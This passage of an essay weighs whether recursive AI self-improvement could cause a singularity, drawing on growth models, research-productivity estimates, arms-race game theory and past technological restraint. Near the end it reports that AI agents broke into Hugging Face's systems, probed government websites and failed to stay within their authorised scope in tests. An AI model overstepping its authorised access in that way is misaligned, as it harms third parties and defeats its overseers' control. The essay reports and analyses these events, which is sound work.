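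No real machine would get there, because the matter and energy within reach are finite and signals cannot travel faster than light, which limits how many operations any machine can perform per second. Whatever e is at the start, it must eventually fall below zero. Thorstad recalls that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population, which implied an infinite number of people by 2026. The world now has a little over eight billion. The curve fitted the past well, but it described a period of acceleration that was about to end. A positive e today would likewise mean that progress accelerates until something runs out, and by then machines might be slightly or vastly better than people.

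Growth can also be very large when e is negative. The curve with e = −0.2 has no ceiling, and after a century it is about 160,000 times its starting level.

To learn the sign of e, researchers would have to compare how fast AI improves at different levels of I, with the number of human researchers, the supply of chips and the budget held constant. The historical record does not allow this comparison, because all three have grown along with I.

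They would also need a unit of intelligence. The AI researcher Toby Walsh points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that measuring intelligence on a logarithmic scale turns exponential growth into a straight line, so the sign of e partly reflects the choice of scale. Kelly goes further in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog The Technium, and denies that there is a single quantity to measure. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person can do, but nobody concludes that squirrels are more intelligent than people. Kelly expects many new kinds of mind, each better than people at some things.

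This is a good objection to charts that place mice, people and machines on one line. But an intelligence explosion requires growth in only one ability, the ability to improve AI, and part of that ability has a natural unit. Researchers can measure how much computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard, and an algorithm that needs half as much is twice as efficient.

### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

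Thorstad thinks e in the equation would turn negative long before machines were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and the remaining ones are harder to catch. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, while the growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen, and Moore's law continued only because companies put in far more money and people. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not solve this, because the problems themselves get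 harder.

A commenter on *Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that progress can accelerate even if every doubling is harder than the last, as long as the AI systems' research output grows faster than the difficulty. Thorstad's own example shows that this requirement could be modest. At one doubling every two years, Moore's law produced 21 or 22 doublings in that period, so an eighteenfold rise in effort works out to about 14 percent more effort for each doubling. If computers had been doing the research, and twice the computing power had meant at least 14 percent more research, the doublings would have continued at the same pace without any more people. Diminishing returns alone are therefore not enough to make e negative, because e also depends on how much each improvement adds to the research effort.

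Bottlenecks could keep that contribution small. If a machine speeds up nine-tenths of a process without limit but the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad thinks some steps will be hard to speed up, such as mining materials, building chip factories and generating power. The transistors in the best chips are already about ten times the diameter of an atom, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. Kelly makes a similar point about knowledge. He calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism", and argues that no amount of thought will reveal how cells age without many slow experiments.

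A tenfold speed-up would still be enormous, fitting a decade of research into a year. But it would be a single jump, and Chalmers's induction requires the machines to overcome each new bottleneck as they reach it.

Thorstad's other main objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. Kurzweil conceded something similar when Kelly asked him for evidence of exponential progress in AI. He answered that each further level of ability takes exponentially more computation, so people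 add levels linearly.

Some of these measures are already logarithmic, which makes this argument weaker than it looks. In the Elo system for rating chess players, a player with a 400-point lead has ten times the expected score of the weaker player. Someone who gains 400 points every decade gets ten times better each decade when measured by the ratio of expected scores, but improves by a fixed amount when measured in Elo points. Nobody knows which measure better tracks the ability to do AI research, so the survey does not establish the sign of e.

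Thorstad also argues that decades of accelerating growth would be extraordinary, so predicting them requires extraordinary evidence. The commenter answers that the world economy has followed an accelerating curve over the very long run, so further acceleration would continue an old pattern. That is a reason to give the hypothesis a higher starting probability than Thorstad does. However, world population also followed an accelerating curve, and its growth later stopped accelerating.

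In the same discussion, readers ask why growth has to last, since a few days might be enough. The reply in Thorstad's defence is that a short burst would resemble the growth of population since 1800, which was impressive but not a break in history. This seems wrong if the burst makes machines more intelligent than people. Thorstad makes a strong case that nobody has shown a machine orders of magnitude more intelligent than a human to be feasible. But a machine only somewhat more intelligent might still cause change faster than people could control it, and would be enough for Vinge's version of the singularity.

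### Walsh and Yampolskiy

Walsh also distinguishes superhuman AI from an intelligence explosion. In 2016 he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but doubted that it would improve itself exponentially. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy answered each of Walsh's six arguments against this in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). Yampolskiy had published nearly the same arguments himself in 2015, but thought an explosion more likely than Walsh did.

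Walsh, borrowing an example from Vinge, argues that a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. Yampolskiy replies that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn, and that an old processor too slow to recognise live speech could do so if it were sped up. Nobody has tested whether a faster-thinking dog could learn chess, but the example matters less once a machine can already do some research, because a tenfold increase in speed then produces ten times as much research.

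Walsh also doubts that human intelligence is a special threshold. He argues that Copernicus and Darwin taught people that they are not at the centre of things, and that nothing guarantees that a machine as intelligent as a person will lead to runaway improvement. Yampolskiy replies that, by the Church-Turing thesis, a person with unlimited time and paper can compute whatever any computer can. But as Kelly notes, the thesis ignores speed, so it cannot show that improvement would be quick. The better reply is that people currently improve AI, so a machine that matches them adds to the research workforce, and companies can copy it. Walsh would answer that people and such machines may not be clever enough to start runaway improvement, and the Church-Turing thesis cannot rule that out.

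He considers it one of his strongest arguments that being good at a task is different from being good at improving at it. Deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but this had done nothing to improve deep learning itself. People find it much easier to learn a subject than to get better at learning in general. Average scores on intelligence tests have risen over the past century, but slowly. Yampolskiy replies that a machine better than people at everything would by definition be better at AI research, though he concedes that the objection is probably the strongest of the six. Since then, language models have begun to help write and optimise the software that trains their successors, though how much they help is an empirical question. The two kinds of skill are therefore less separate than they were in 2016.

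Walsh illustrates diminishing returns with a mathematical example. If the first redesign adds half the starting intelligence, and every later one adds half as much as the one before, the total never reaches double the start. Yampolskiy answers that shrinking gains can still add up to infinity, as in the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. That is true, but the sum takes 12,367 terms to pass 10. A machine whose gains shrank in this way would improve without limit, but its progress would not look like an explosion.

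Walsh's last two arguments are that physical laws constrain every machine and that intelligence might have limits of its own, much as brain size seems to limit how many stable relationships a person can maintain. Yampolskiy replies that such limits may lie far above the human level. Neither has evidence about where the limits are, but it would be a surprising coincidence if human intelligence were close to the maximum, since evolution had to keep the skull small enough to fit through the birth canal.

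Computational complexity is a more definite limit. If a problem of size n takes 2^n steps, a computer a million times faster can handle problems only about 20 units larger in the same time. Undecidable problems, for which no general procedure exists, stay undecidable at any speed. Yampolskiy answers that superintelligence does not require solving these problems. He also suggests that quantum computers or machines beyond any known model of computation could escape the limits, but quantum computers cannot solve undecidable problems either, and nobody has built a machine of the other kind. Walsh himself accepts that complexity results usually concern the worst case and that much of AI uses methods that work well enough in practice. People design AI systems without solving such problems exactly, and presumably machines could too.

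### Measuring AI's contribution to AI research

The most detailed recent attempt to estimate the sign of e is *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and seven other economists and AI researchers (2026). They ask whether AI progress could speed up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training chips. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration". They argue that it would not necessarily happen even if machines took over all the research, because each new idea might be harder to find or another input might run short.

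Their main condition multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (research gained from better AI) × (better AI gained from better algorithms) > 1

Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1 percent change in another. The return to research is the long-run percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency for each 1 percent of growth in research effort. When the product is more than 1, each improvement in algorithms leads to a proportionally larger one, which corresponds to a positive e.

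Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Models trained with ten times as much compute score about 15 points higher, and the researchers assume that algorithmic improvements raise scores in the same way. They have almost no direct evidence on how much a better AI adds to research, so they calculate the break-even point, which is that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent.

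They then compare this threshold with a rough estimate of the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the company Anthropic, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Studies at that time had not clearly found that AI made engineers faster, and one influential trial found that it slowed them down. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold of 15 percent would have taken a gain of more than ninefold.

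The conclusion that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining depends on some very uncertain figures. The threefold annual growth in efficiency comes from a 2024 study of one stage of training, and a 2026 estimate for the whole process is tenfold. Using the tenfold figure and changing nothing else roughly doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent per point implied by the fourfold estimate. But the fourfold estimate is probably much too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that assesses the capabilities and risks of AI, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain is only about 4 percent per point.

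Engineers are also only one input to research. An older estimate put salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour counts for a third of research effort, making engineers four times as productive raises total effort by only about 60 percent, or 3 percent per point. So the threshold has probably not been passed, though no one has measured the margin well. In a research note, METR (2026), two members of the team call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

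Cunningham and colleagues also think that the contribution of each point has been increasing. They cite Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models that Anthropic released in 2025. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and eight times as much code is not eight times as much progress. The second result is the more interesting one if it holds up elsewhere, because choosing what to try next is the part of research that sceptics most often say only people can do.

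Spending has risen even faster. In July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Willison (2026), a programmer's blog, describes an OpenAI chart on which the median researcher's daily use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Willison guesses that access to a new model caused the steep rise in late July. These figures show that researchers find the tools worth using, but they measure inputs, and a share that grew a hundredfold could still be small if it started tiny.

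A test by METR better shows what AI systems achieve on their own. Volunteers compete to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as quickly as possible, and 82 improvements have made training 33 times faster. According to The Decoder, a news site, METR estimated that each 1 percent speed-up took people about 16 hours of work, most of it on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a version that people had already optimised heavily, and the models made only small contributions. The test covers one narrow task, and the estimate of human effort is very uncertain, but an intelligence explosion would need this kind of improvement after the easy gains are gone.

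Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI systems used in AI research to a robot that helps someone pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, the harvest speeds up at first, but then the person is left with the high ones. An intelligence explosion depends on whether better robots reach higher branches faster than the low ones empty. Published evaluations fit this picture so far. Recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but they often fail at complicated debugging.

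### If machines did all the research

These estimates concern AI that assists people. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider systems that could handle the entire development of new AI, from forming research questions to testing the results. They argue that the feedback could then be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers. In the simplest case, progress therefore accelerates if doubling research effort more than doubles efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues use a return of about 1, which is right on this boundary, so fairly small errors in the data could change the conclusion about whether progress accelerates.

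The simplest case also overlooks that artificial researchers would need chips for experiments as well as for thinking. In 2024, OpenAI spent about 90 percent of its research compute on work other than final training runs. Attempts to estimate how well extra researchers can substitute for extra experiments have been inconclusive. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute that experiments need, which would ease this limit as progress continued.

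That reply works less well if new algorithms help only at large scale, and some evidence suggests they do. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T)·T, where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T stays at 100, raising A from 1 to 100 raises C from 100 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect. In that case, an explosion driven by software alone would stall until someone built more computers.

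More researchers may also get in one another's way, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others no matter how many researchers there are. Davidson and Houlden, who model how large and how fast a software explosion would be, include diminishing returns to parallel work and a limit on how efficient software can get. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a July report in which Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argues that such limits could delay a singularity even after machines have automated research.

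On the other hand, better AI earns money, which buys more chips and data to improve AI further. This slower loop could sustain acceleration even if software improvements alone could not. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely to begin with abilities that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. AI might then improve very rapidly at writing training code without improving much at medicine or management. Machines would be designing better machines, but none would be ultraintelligent in Good's sense.

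Forecasts vary widely. In a METR study in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029. Among superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests, the median was 8 percent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. These forecasts are compatible, since an AI system could build its successor without doing so any faster than people would have.

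### Intractability

Everything so far assumes that human-level AI is feasible. Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that building it by machine learning is computationally intractable. They imagine an engineer with ideal methods and as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, who must find a program of limited size that matches human behaviour appreciably more often than chance would. They prove that a practical method for this task would also solve problems that most computer scientists believe no practical method can solve, because the time required grows too fast as the problems get larger. They conclude that any AI systems people build in the near future will be at best decoys.

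The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. The theorem concerns a method that must work for any pattern of behaviour, including patterns that are practically impossible to learn. Human behaviour is one highly structured pattern, and learning systems have built-in tendencies that may suit it. To repair the proof, somebody would have to define "human-like" precisely and show that human-like behaviour is among the hard patterns. Guerzhoy's objection seems to defeat the claim of a proof, though it does not show that the task is easy.

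People exist, so some physical process can produce human intelligence without an impossible amount of computation. This doesn't show that engineers can do it quickly, because evolution took a very long time and had no target to match. But an intelligence explosion would need a machine that is good at improving AI, and such a machine would not have to imitate human conversation, humour or error.

### Whether to drop the concept

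Another objection is that nobody should ask whether a singularity is feasible, because the concept is defective on all three possible readings. Taken literally, a singularity is a point where a function grows without bound, as 1/x does at zero. Such points appear in theories, like the infinite density at the centre of a black hole, but probably never in nature. Taken as a metaphor for explosive technological growth, the concept lacks sufficient evidence, because an S-curve fits the historical data as well as an exponential does. If the word has neither meaning, claims about a singularity are nonsense. Proponents of this objection conclude that researchers would do better to drop the concept and work on real problems.

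The literal reading fails for the reasons that rule out an infinite I. But physicists who doubt that density ever becomes infinite still study black holes, and Chalmers never needed an infinity. The objection to the metaphorical reading is about evidence and gives no reason to drop the concept. If two curves fit the data so far, both hypotheses are meaningful, and later data could favour one of them. The claim that algorithmic progress would speed up with the number of people and chips held constant is testable, and Cunningham and colleagues list the figures that AI companies would have to publish for anyone to test it properly.

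The trilemma has more force against loose uses of the word. The economist Robin Hanson uses "singularity" for any overwhelming departure from earlier trends, such as the Big Bang, the beginning of farming and the Industrial Revolution. Singularities in that sense are certainly feasible, but that doesn't show whether machines can keep designing better machines.

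## Whether people could prevent a singularity

Nobody has shown that a singularity is feasible. Vinge expected that if it was, it would happen, because a country that banned it would only let a rival get there first. Whether he was right depends on what rivals expect to gain from racing. The history of other valuable technologies also provides some evidence about how well people can hold back from developing them.

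### The race as a game

Take two rivals, A and B, who might be companies or countries. Each decides whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back, without knowing what the other will decide. The table gives the value of each outcome, first for A and then for B:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and each gets 1 when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is a fair model of Vinge's argument. It explains why he thought understanding the threat would not help, since both players can see the problem and still have no reason to stop racing.

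Now suppose that racing alone is so dangerous, even for the winner, that it is worth only 2. If one player holds back, the other then does better by holding back too, so mutual restraint becomes stable. But mutual racing is also stable, because a player who stops while the other continues drops from 1 to 0.

Which of these happens depends on what each player expects of the other. If p is the chance that B holds back, then A gets 3p on average by holding back and 2p + (1 − p) by racing, so holding back is better when p is above 1/2. More generally, if racing alone is worth x, A should hold back when:

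p > 1/(4 − x)

If x is 0, a bit more than a 25 percent chance that the rival will hold back is enough. If x is 2.5, the chance must be more than 67 percent, and if x is 3 or more, even certainty is not enough.

Much of the disagreement over whether rivals could stop is therefore about the value of x. In *On Inevitability*, Borretti thinks it is very low for both China and the United States. Restraint is then possible if both governments believe x is low and each knows that the other does. If one of them thinks x is 4, it will race whatever the other does, and the other should then race too, however frightened it is.

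Besides danger, a short lead could also lower x, because the value of winning depends on how long the lead lasts. *Data-centre slowdown*, an opinion piece in the Indian newspaper Mint, argues that the first laboratory with a fully self-improving model might be ahead for only a month or two, because fast followers keep overtaking the leader. If so, racing alone is worth little more than racing together, and restraint could be stable even between rivals who think AI is perfectly safe. A month could still be decisive, however, if the leader used it to disable everyone else. Some strategists would lower x deliberately by threatening sabotage, through cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres, against any state that tries to get superintelligence alone, though somebody may then have to carry out the threat.

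Inspection can make restraint stable even when x is 4. Suppose that inspectors catch a secret racer with probability q, early enough for the other side to start racing too. Cheating is then worth 4(1 − q) + q, or 4 − 3q, which is less than 3 if q is above 1/3. Inspectors could therefore miss almost two-thirds of cheats and still deter cheating. The difficult part is catching them early enough, because discovering a secret project is not much use if it is about to finish.

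Mutual restraint becomes harder as the number of developers grows. When x is 2, a developer with one rival that is 90 percent likely to hold back can reasonably hold back too. With nine such rivals deciding independently, the chance that all of them hold back is only 39 percent, so the developer should race.

### What people have given up

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, collects cases in which people could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but did not pursue it because of harm that would fall mainly on others. In one respect, restraint was harder in these cases than it would be with superintelligence, since anyone who fears superintelligence expects it to harm its builders too.

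| Technology | What people held back | For how long | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Certain experiments | Less than a year, from 1974 | Research resumed under rules |
| Nuclear weapons | Most national programmes | Since the treaty of 1968 | Nine states have them |
| Biological weapons | Production and stockpiling | Since the treaty came into force in 1975 | A large secret Soviet programme |
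| Nuclear power | Plants in some countries | Since 1987 in Italy | Many other countries build them |
| Human cloning | Cloned children | One to three decades, depending on when it became feasible | None known |
| Human germline editing | Children with edited genes | Since it became feasible in the 2010s | One scientist in China |
| Cooling the planet with aerosols | Large-scale use and most experiments | Since the 1970s | Research papers since 2006 |

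Barnett and colleagues think nuclear weapons are the true test, because nothing else does what they do, and they point out that many countries developed and stockpiled them anyway. But most countries did not. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in The Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025), notes that governments abandoned most of the roughly three dozen nuclear programmes that have existed, and that the number of warheads is below 20 percent of its 1986 peak. He credits deliberate statecraft, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) likewise describes a system of verification and export controls that was "remarkably successful", though it warns that this order is now crumbling. (It also claims that nuclear powers have never fought each other directly, which overlooks the war between India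 and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999.)

A ban only as successful as the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would not be nearly good enough to prevent a singularity. India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea all built nuclear weapons after 1968, about one new nuclear state every fifteen years. The world could absorb these failures because one more nuclear state did not transform it. India, which never signed the treaty, tested a nuclear device six years after it opened for signature. If superintelligence needs only one builder, a ban that one country broke or ignored that soon would be a complete failure.

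Some of the states that gave up on nuclear weapons had a kind of substitute for them. South Korea, for example, abandoned its programme in the 1970s but kept American protection. This partly supports Barnett and colleagues, but it also suggests what an AI treaty might offer. Lovely proposes that countries that agree to limits should share widely in the benefits of advanced AI.

Lovely also doubts that the bomb itself was inevitable. He quotes the historian Philip Zelikow, who says it is unclear when, or possibly even if, anyone would have built one had the United States not done so during the Second World War. Zelikow's doubt about the timing is persuasive, since the American project was enormous and was motivated in part by a mistaken belief that Germany was ahead. His doubt that anyone else would have built a bomb at all is less persuasive, because British scientists had concluded by 1941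 that one was feasible and Soviet physicists started their own programme during the war.

Nearly every country has joined the treaty that bans biological weapons, but the treaty has no inspectors, so the Soviet Union was able to sign it and then secretly build the largest biological weapons programme in history. In the terms of the game, Soviet leaders apparently thought that x was high and q was low. The ban has still had some effect, since almost nobody has used such weapons in war since then. But countries also have other reasons not to use them, because they are hard to control and a state with nuclear weapons has little need of them.

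People seem to have successfully resisted human cloning, but only for about one generation, as Barnett and colleagues point out. They also seem right that its benefits come too slowly to be very tempting. A government that cloned its best physicist would have to wait twenty-five years for the clone to become a physicist, and the clone might choose another career. People have been less successful in preventing germline editing, which changes genes that children will pass on. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Nobody is known to have repeated the experiment, so the punishment may have deterred others, but it came after the children were born.

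AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* examines technologies with larger immediate benefits, of which nuclear power is the most familiar. Italy banned it, and safety regulation in the United States made plants about ten times as expensive to build. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates what countries gave up at $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. Until about 1970, every doubling of the world's nuclear capacity reduced the cost of a new plant by a constant fraction. Once countries built fewer plants, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, so plants stayed expensive and countries had less reason to build more. France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, so Borretti exaggerates when he calls it effectively illegal everywhere.

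Reflecting sunlight with aerosols might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century and cost perhaps a thousandth of that. Climate scientists long treated research on it as taboo. The taboo weakened after the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006, and within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold. Activists and scientists have still stopped many of the experiments that would come before any large-scale use. This case is encouraging for people who want to stop a technology early, because a small research community held this one back for decades. But it also suggests that one prestigious member could undo much of that work.

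Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers, might have brought forward Covid vaccines by more than a month. Yet nobody ran one for a Covid vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines tested by the usual methods. AI Impacts suggests this is because ethics boards are blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something useful. Such trials were rare but not forbidden, and researchers ran at least 60 of them on other diseases between 1970 and 2018.

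Nobody knows how strong the temptation was in these cases. If Pfizer had saved a hundred thousand lives by finishing its trial sooner, it would have captured only a small part of the benefit. A country that cooled the planet alone would have shared the benefits with everybody else. AI Impacts regards this as the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. It expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily, and AI companies can already charge customers every month.

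### Why some restraint lasts

Barnett and colleagues attribute the limits on nuclear power to the availability of substitutes. They think restraint fails when a technology offers something irreplaceable. Catholic monarchies censored printers in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries but could not stop Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but people smuggled the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition, but encryption software spread across the internet and the policy collapsed within five years.

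Substitutes make it easier to restrict a technology, and people often develop them because they want to restrict it. When governments agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, regulation encouraged both research into alternatives and their adoption. Drago makes a similar argument about renewable energy, which for a long time could not compete with fossil fuels, but governments funded it until it could. So the lack of a substitute today does not show that restraint must fail. Drago hopes that AI that assists workers can become a substitute for AI that replaces them. That might satisfy many employers, but it would be less likely to satisfy an army that wants a decisive weapon.

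Another explanation for the failures that Barnett and colleagues list is that printed pages, machine designs and encryption software are easy to copy and hide. A nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which countries make in large plants that other countries can often detect. This explains why controls on nuclear weapons worked better than controls on encryption, even though nuclear weapons have no good substitute either. Restraint should therefore be easiest when a technology depends on something scarce and visible.

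A broader theory, military–economic adaptationism, holds that competition between societies limits which technologies they can safely refuse. A society that refuses an important technology becomes weaker or poorer than its rivals, which may then conquer or displace it. On this view, people have plenty of choice within one country over a few years, but much less in a world of competing states over centuries. For example, Italy could give up nuclear power because importing electricity did not leave it vulnerable to France.

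Japan is the most famous example of a society that rejected a weapon. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 1)* retells the account in Noel Perrin's 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun*, in which Japan turned from firearms back to more primitive weapons in the seventeenth century. The story is controversial, and the essay notes that it needs many caveats. If Perrin was roughly right, the case still fits the theory well, because Japan's rulers had ended the civil wars and faced little danger from abroad, and they rearmed soon after American warships arrived in 1853. *No True Scotland*, an essay on technological divergence, argues that premodern cases like this deserve some weight, but acknowledges the objection that they may have little to do with modern technology.

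This theory suggests that one country would struggle to stop AI by itself. A worldwide agreement would have a better chance, because the world as a whole has no outside rival. Under such an agreement, competition would matter only if some country refused to join or managed to cheat.

### Few developers, falling costs

Building frontier AI currently depends on scarce, visible resources. Borretti emphasises that only a few companies do it and that they spend hundreds of billions of dollars. Lovely adds that they need huge arrays of chips from a highly monopolistic industry. He thinks governments could require cloud providers to halt training runs that break safety rules, and could choose a threshold that affects only developers able to spend more than $100 million on a single run. Skilled people are scarce too. Drago notes that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and reportedly had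 to add half a billion more before he accepted. If only a few hundred people can advance frontier AI, their refusal to do so would matter a great deal.

Governments may not find these companies easy to control. Borretti says they have little political power to oppose regulation, but Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, the largest initial public offering in history according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A company that can raise that much can presumably afford to lobby against regulation.

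A threshold in dollars would also lose its effect over time. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues use. A model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1.2 million in four years and about $46,000 in seven, even if chips got no cheaper. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but they would have to monitor more and more people. The first superintelligence might cost far more than today's models, which would give regulators more time. But its cost would fall even if nobody built it, unless regulators also slowed research on algorithms.

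A trained model is easier to smuggle than a data centre because it is a large file of numbers, called weights. Whoever steals the file avoids the cost of training. In this respect, AI is more like encryption than uranium. UA.News reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make their weights harder to steal.

Inspectors would also find AI training harder to identify than a nuclear plant. AI Impacts points out that a data centre training an AI may be hard to distinguish from one updating a search engine. Inspectors could still count the chips and record how their owners use them, but this would require the owners' cooperation or very intrusive monitoring.

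For the next few years, AI looks easier to restrain than nuclear weapons were, because only a couple of countries can compete at the frontier. If costs keep falling, it may later become harder to restrain, more like encryption. Anyone who wants to prevent superintelligence permanently would have to use the next few years to prepare for that change.

### What companies and governments did in 2025 and 2026

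In October 2025 the Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Prominent AI researchers signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but the leading companies went on building more capable systems.

By the following autumn, the heads of some of these companies were asking for limits themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling on AI companies, including his own, to slow down, as EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) reports. Altman said he agreed. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that getting companies and countries to slow down could be even harder than negotiating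 the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

OpenAI had already paused part of its training for two weeks in August, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In late September it announced a wider pause for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this pause to agents that had probed government websites. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests. But by 19 November OpenAI had newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. Anthropic and Google had also released new models.

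On 30 November Amodei published a second part of his essay and announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a language model. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. Smaller research projects continued, so the company will recover some of the lost time. Anthropic also barred each new frontier model from working on its successors for 14 days, except on safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which he compares to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

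Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, pointed out with some amusement that the same statement called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

A company might call for limits without being afraid of anything, because limits can keep out competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that rules only rich laboratories can afford to follow would let them "close the club", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also complains that Amodei does not explain who would control the regulators. The delays are therefore better evidence than the essays. A company that postpones a frontier model in the middle of a race gives up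 a great deal, and it would not do so if it believed the prisoner's dilemma described its position exactly.

The delays are short, however. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Six weeks is between 12 and 23 percent of that lead over China. If every new model were delayed by the full 90 days that Amodei proposes, a six-month lead would be gone after two models. The actual time lost would be less, since people and older models could keep working during the wait.

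Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks delays on this scale are much too short. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China. Amodei considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and convince China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race.

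In the game's terms, pausing first is meant to raise China's estimate of p. The danger is that A holds back while B races, leaving A with 0. But A chooses only once in the game, whereas a country with a six-month lead could pause for two months, see what its rival does and still be ahead. This makes Lifland's plan less reckless than it might seem, provided that American intelligence agencies can tell whether Chinese laboratories have slowed down. The plan would be much riskier if the lead were a few weeks.

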